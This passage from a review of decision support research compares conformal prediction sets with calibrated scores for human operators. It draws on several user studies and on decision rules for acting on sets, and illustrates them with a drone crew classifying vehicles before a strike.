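Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people should be free to choose a label outside the set. The study collected about 194,000 judgements from 2,751 people, who sorted images into 16 classes. A strict rule required people to choose from the set, while a lenient rule let them select "Other" and name any class. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. Across the range of settings that performed well, people were consistently more accurate under the strict rule.

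*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives a likely reason. When people could choose labels outside the set, they got fewer cases right where the set lacked the correct label than they got wrong where the set contained it. As described, though, the second count includes people who chose a wrong label from within the set, and requiring them to choose from the set would not prevent those errors. This study did not compare sets with scores either.

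Only Zhang and colleagues compared sets with scores. They divided 600 people equally between four displays: no advice, the model's top label with its score, its top ten labels with scores, and a conformal set built to contain the correct label 95% of the time. Each person labelled four ordinary photographs and 12 corrupted ones, and could choose any of 1,000 classes. Sets did no better than scores on ordinary photographs, and sometimes worse, but people were more accurate with sets on corrupted ones, especially when the sets were short.

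The advantage on corrupted photographs arises because the table covers the photographs that were hard for the model. Each row contains ten photographs.

| Hard photographs | Top label right | Truth in top ten | Truth in conformal set | Average length of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, shorter sets | 40% | 100% | 90% | 8 |
| Ordinary, longer sets | 50% | 90% | 90% | 52 |
| Corrupted, shorter sets | 0% | 60% | 90% | 30 |
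| Corrupted, longer sets | 10% | 20% | 90% | 91 |

The sets included the correct label more often on hard corrupted photographs largely because they were three to nine times as long as the top-ten list. The photographs selected for the trial also made the sets look somewhat better than usual, since sets more typically included the correct label for about 80% of corrupted images. Corruption had also left the scores shown beside the labels poorly calibrated. The trial supports showing sets rather than poorly calibrated scores on unfamiliar images, but it did not test sets against scores corrected for those conditions.

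### Long lists and missing answers

A list of 91 labels would be useless to a crew with seconds to decide. Zhang and colleagues' participants took about 20 minutes for 16 photographs, or 75 seconds each, and those with sets or top-ten lists were slightly slower than the rest. In Cresswell and colleagues' study, sets made people clearly faster in only one of three tasks, and people took longest on the cases with the longest sets. People without advice also found those cases hardest, so an operator will tend to get the longest list when they most need help.

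A vehicle classifier with four classes cannot produce such long lists, but "tank, self-propelled gun, truck or car" is no more useful. Raising the target from 90% to 99% makes this problem worse because it adds labels to many sets. The display could show "not identified" whenever a set has more than two labels. However, the 90% rate would then no longer apply to the sets still shown, as the example with 700 shorter sets showed, so the developer would have to test those sets separately.

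A set that omits the right answer can do more harm than a low score, because the operator no longer sees that answer. Under a strict rule, which allows operators to choose only from the set, they are then certain to be wrong. Suppose the sets omit the right answer for 100 of 1,000 vehicles, and an operator working alone would have recognised 60 of those. The strict rule turns all 60 into errors, so the shorter lists must prevent more than 60 errors among the other 900 before the operator benefits. The online participants did benefit, but they had only the image to go on. A drone crew may also have a second sensor or a patrol's report, and forcing it to ignore them would be hard to justify.

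Letting operators choose an answer outside the set helps only if they do so when the set is wrong. Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' study chose a label from the conformal set about as often as the stated coverage rate. For example, they did so 92% of the time when the sets contained the true label in 92% of cases. These matching rates don't show that participants rejected the sets that were wrong.

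Noorani and colleagues propose that an analyst first list the plausible labels. The software then removes some or adds others, using one cutoff for labels on the analyst's list and another for the rest. The developer sets how often the software may delete a true label that the analyst listed, and how often it must add one that the analyst missed. Both limits hold on average and require exchangeable data, but analysts may change how they write their lists once they know how the software responds. The researchers therefore also offer a version with adaptive cutoffs. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, extend the method to a conversation. In a study with online participants, tightening or loosening the limits changed people's accuracy in the expected direction.

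### Deciding from a set

Hullman and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a set doesn't show how likely each of its members is, so there is no single best way to use it. With the cutoff from the first example, a vehicle with 78% for "tank" and 21% for "truck" gets the set "tank or truck", and so does one with 40% and 58%. With calibrated scores, an operator who should send a patrol whenever a tank is more likely than not would send one only to the first vehicle. The operator couldn't make that distinction from the sets, which are identical.

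People use prediction sets in different ways. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants chose a label first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set to narrow down the options before looking more closely. Someone might also treat all the labels in the set as equally likely, or prepare for the worst one. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers should study what operators know and need before deciding which guarantee to offer. They do not conclude that developers should avoid sets, because people often misuse probabilities too.

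One answer is a formal rule for acting on a set. In 2025, Kiyani and colleagues proposed choosing the action whose worst outcome among the listed labels is least bad. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that this ignores the labels that are not listed, which may be rare but disastrous. They derive a rule that minimises the largest average loss consistent with the guarantee. For an action a and a set S, that loss is

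$$L_S(a;\alpha)=\ell_{\text{in}}(a)+\alpha\,\max\{\ell_{\text{out}}(a)-\ell_{\text{in}}(a),\,0\}$$

where ℓ_in is the worst loss if the truth is in the set and ℓ_out is the worst loss if it is not.

The losses used throughout are 9 for striking something that is not a tank and 1 for holding back from a tank. If a 90% set contains only "tank", striking has a value of 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and holding back has a value of 1, so the rule favours striking. But if one of the unlisted possibilities is a bus full of civilians, with a loss of 99, the value of striking rises to 9.9 and the rule favours holding back. The 2025 rule favours striking in both cases. If the set is "tank or truck", both rules favour holding back. If it is "tank or self-propelled gun" and both are legitimate targets, the operator does not need to know which one it is.

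Wang and Dobriban tested their rule on chest X-rays, with software choosing between treatments. When they multiplied the penalty for severe mistakes by ten, the 2025 rule's losses kept growing as the permitted miss rate rose, while their own rule's losses remained stable and it almost eliminated the worst mistakes. With the original penalties, acting directly on calibrated probabilities gave the lowest average loss but many more of the worst mistakes. No people took part, so the test does not show whether an operator could apply the rule under pressure.

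The derivation also assumes that the 90% holds for every kind of case, which ordinary conformal sets do not guarantee. The rule is cautious because a set contains little information. If a calibrated score for "tank" is 99.5%, striking has an expected loss of at most 99 × 0.005, or about 0.5, even with the bus among the possibilities. Holding back would lose about 1, yet an operator with only the 90% set would hold back.

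A calibrated score is therefore more useful than a set for a decision that depends on a threshold, but a short set is more useful for deciding what to check next. Bary and colleagues let the software accept sets with one label and send longer ones to the expert who has been best at telling those labels apart. For example, "tank or self-propelled gun" would go to an analyst who knows armoured vehicles, even if that analyst is poor at naming trucks. In tests with recorded and simulated experts, this method matched or beat others that needed far more labels from each expert. A display could combine the two by showing a calibrated score for the top label with one or two alternatives beside it, but none of these trials tested that design.
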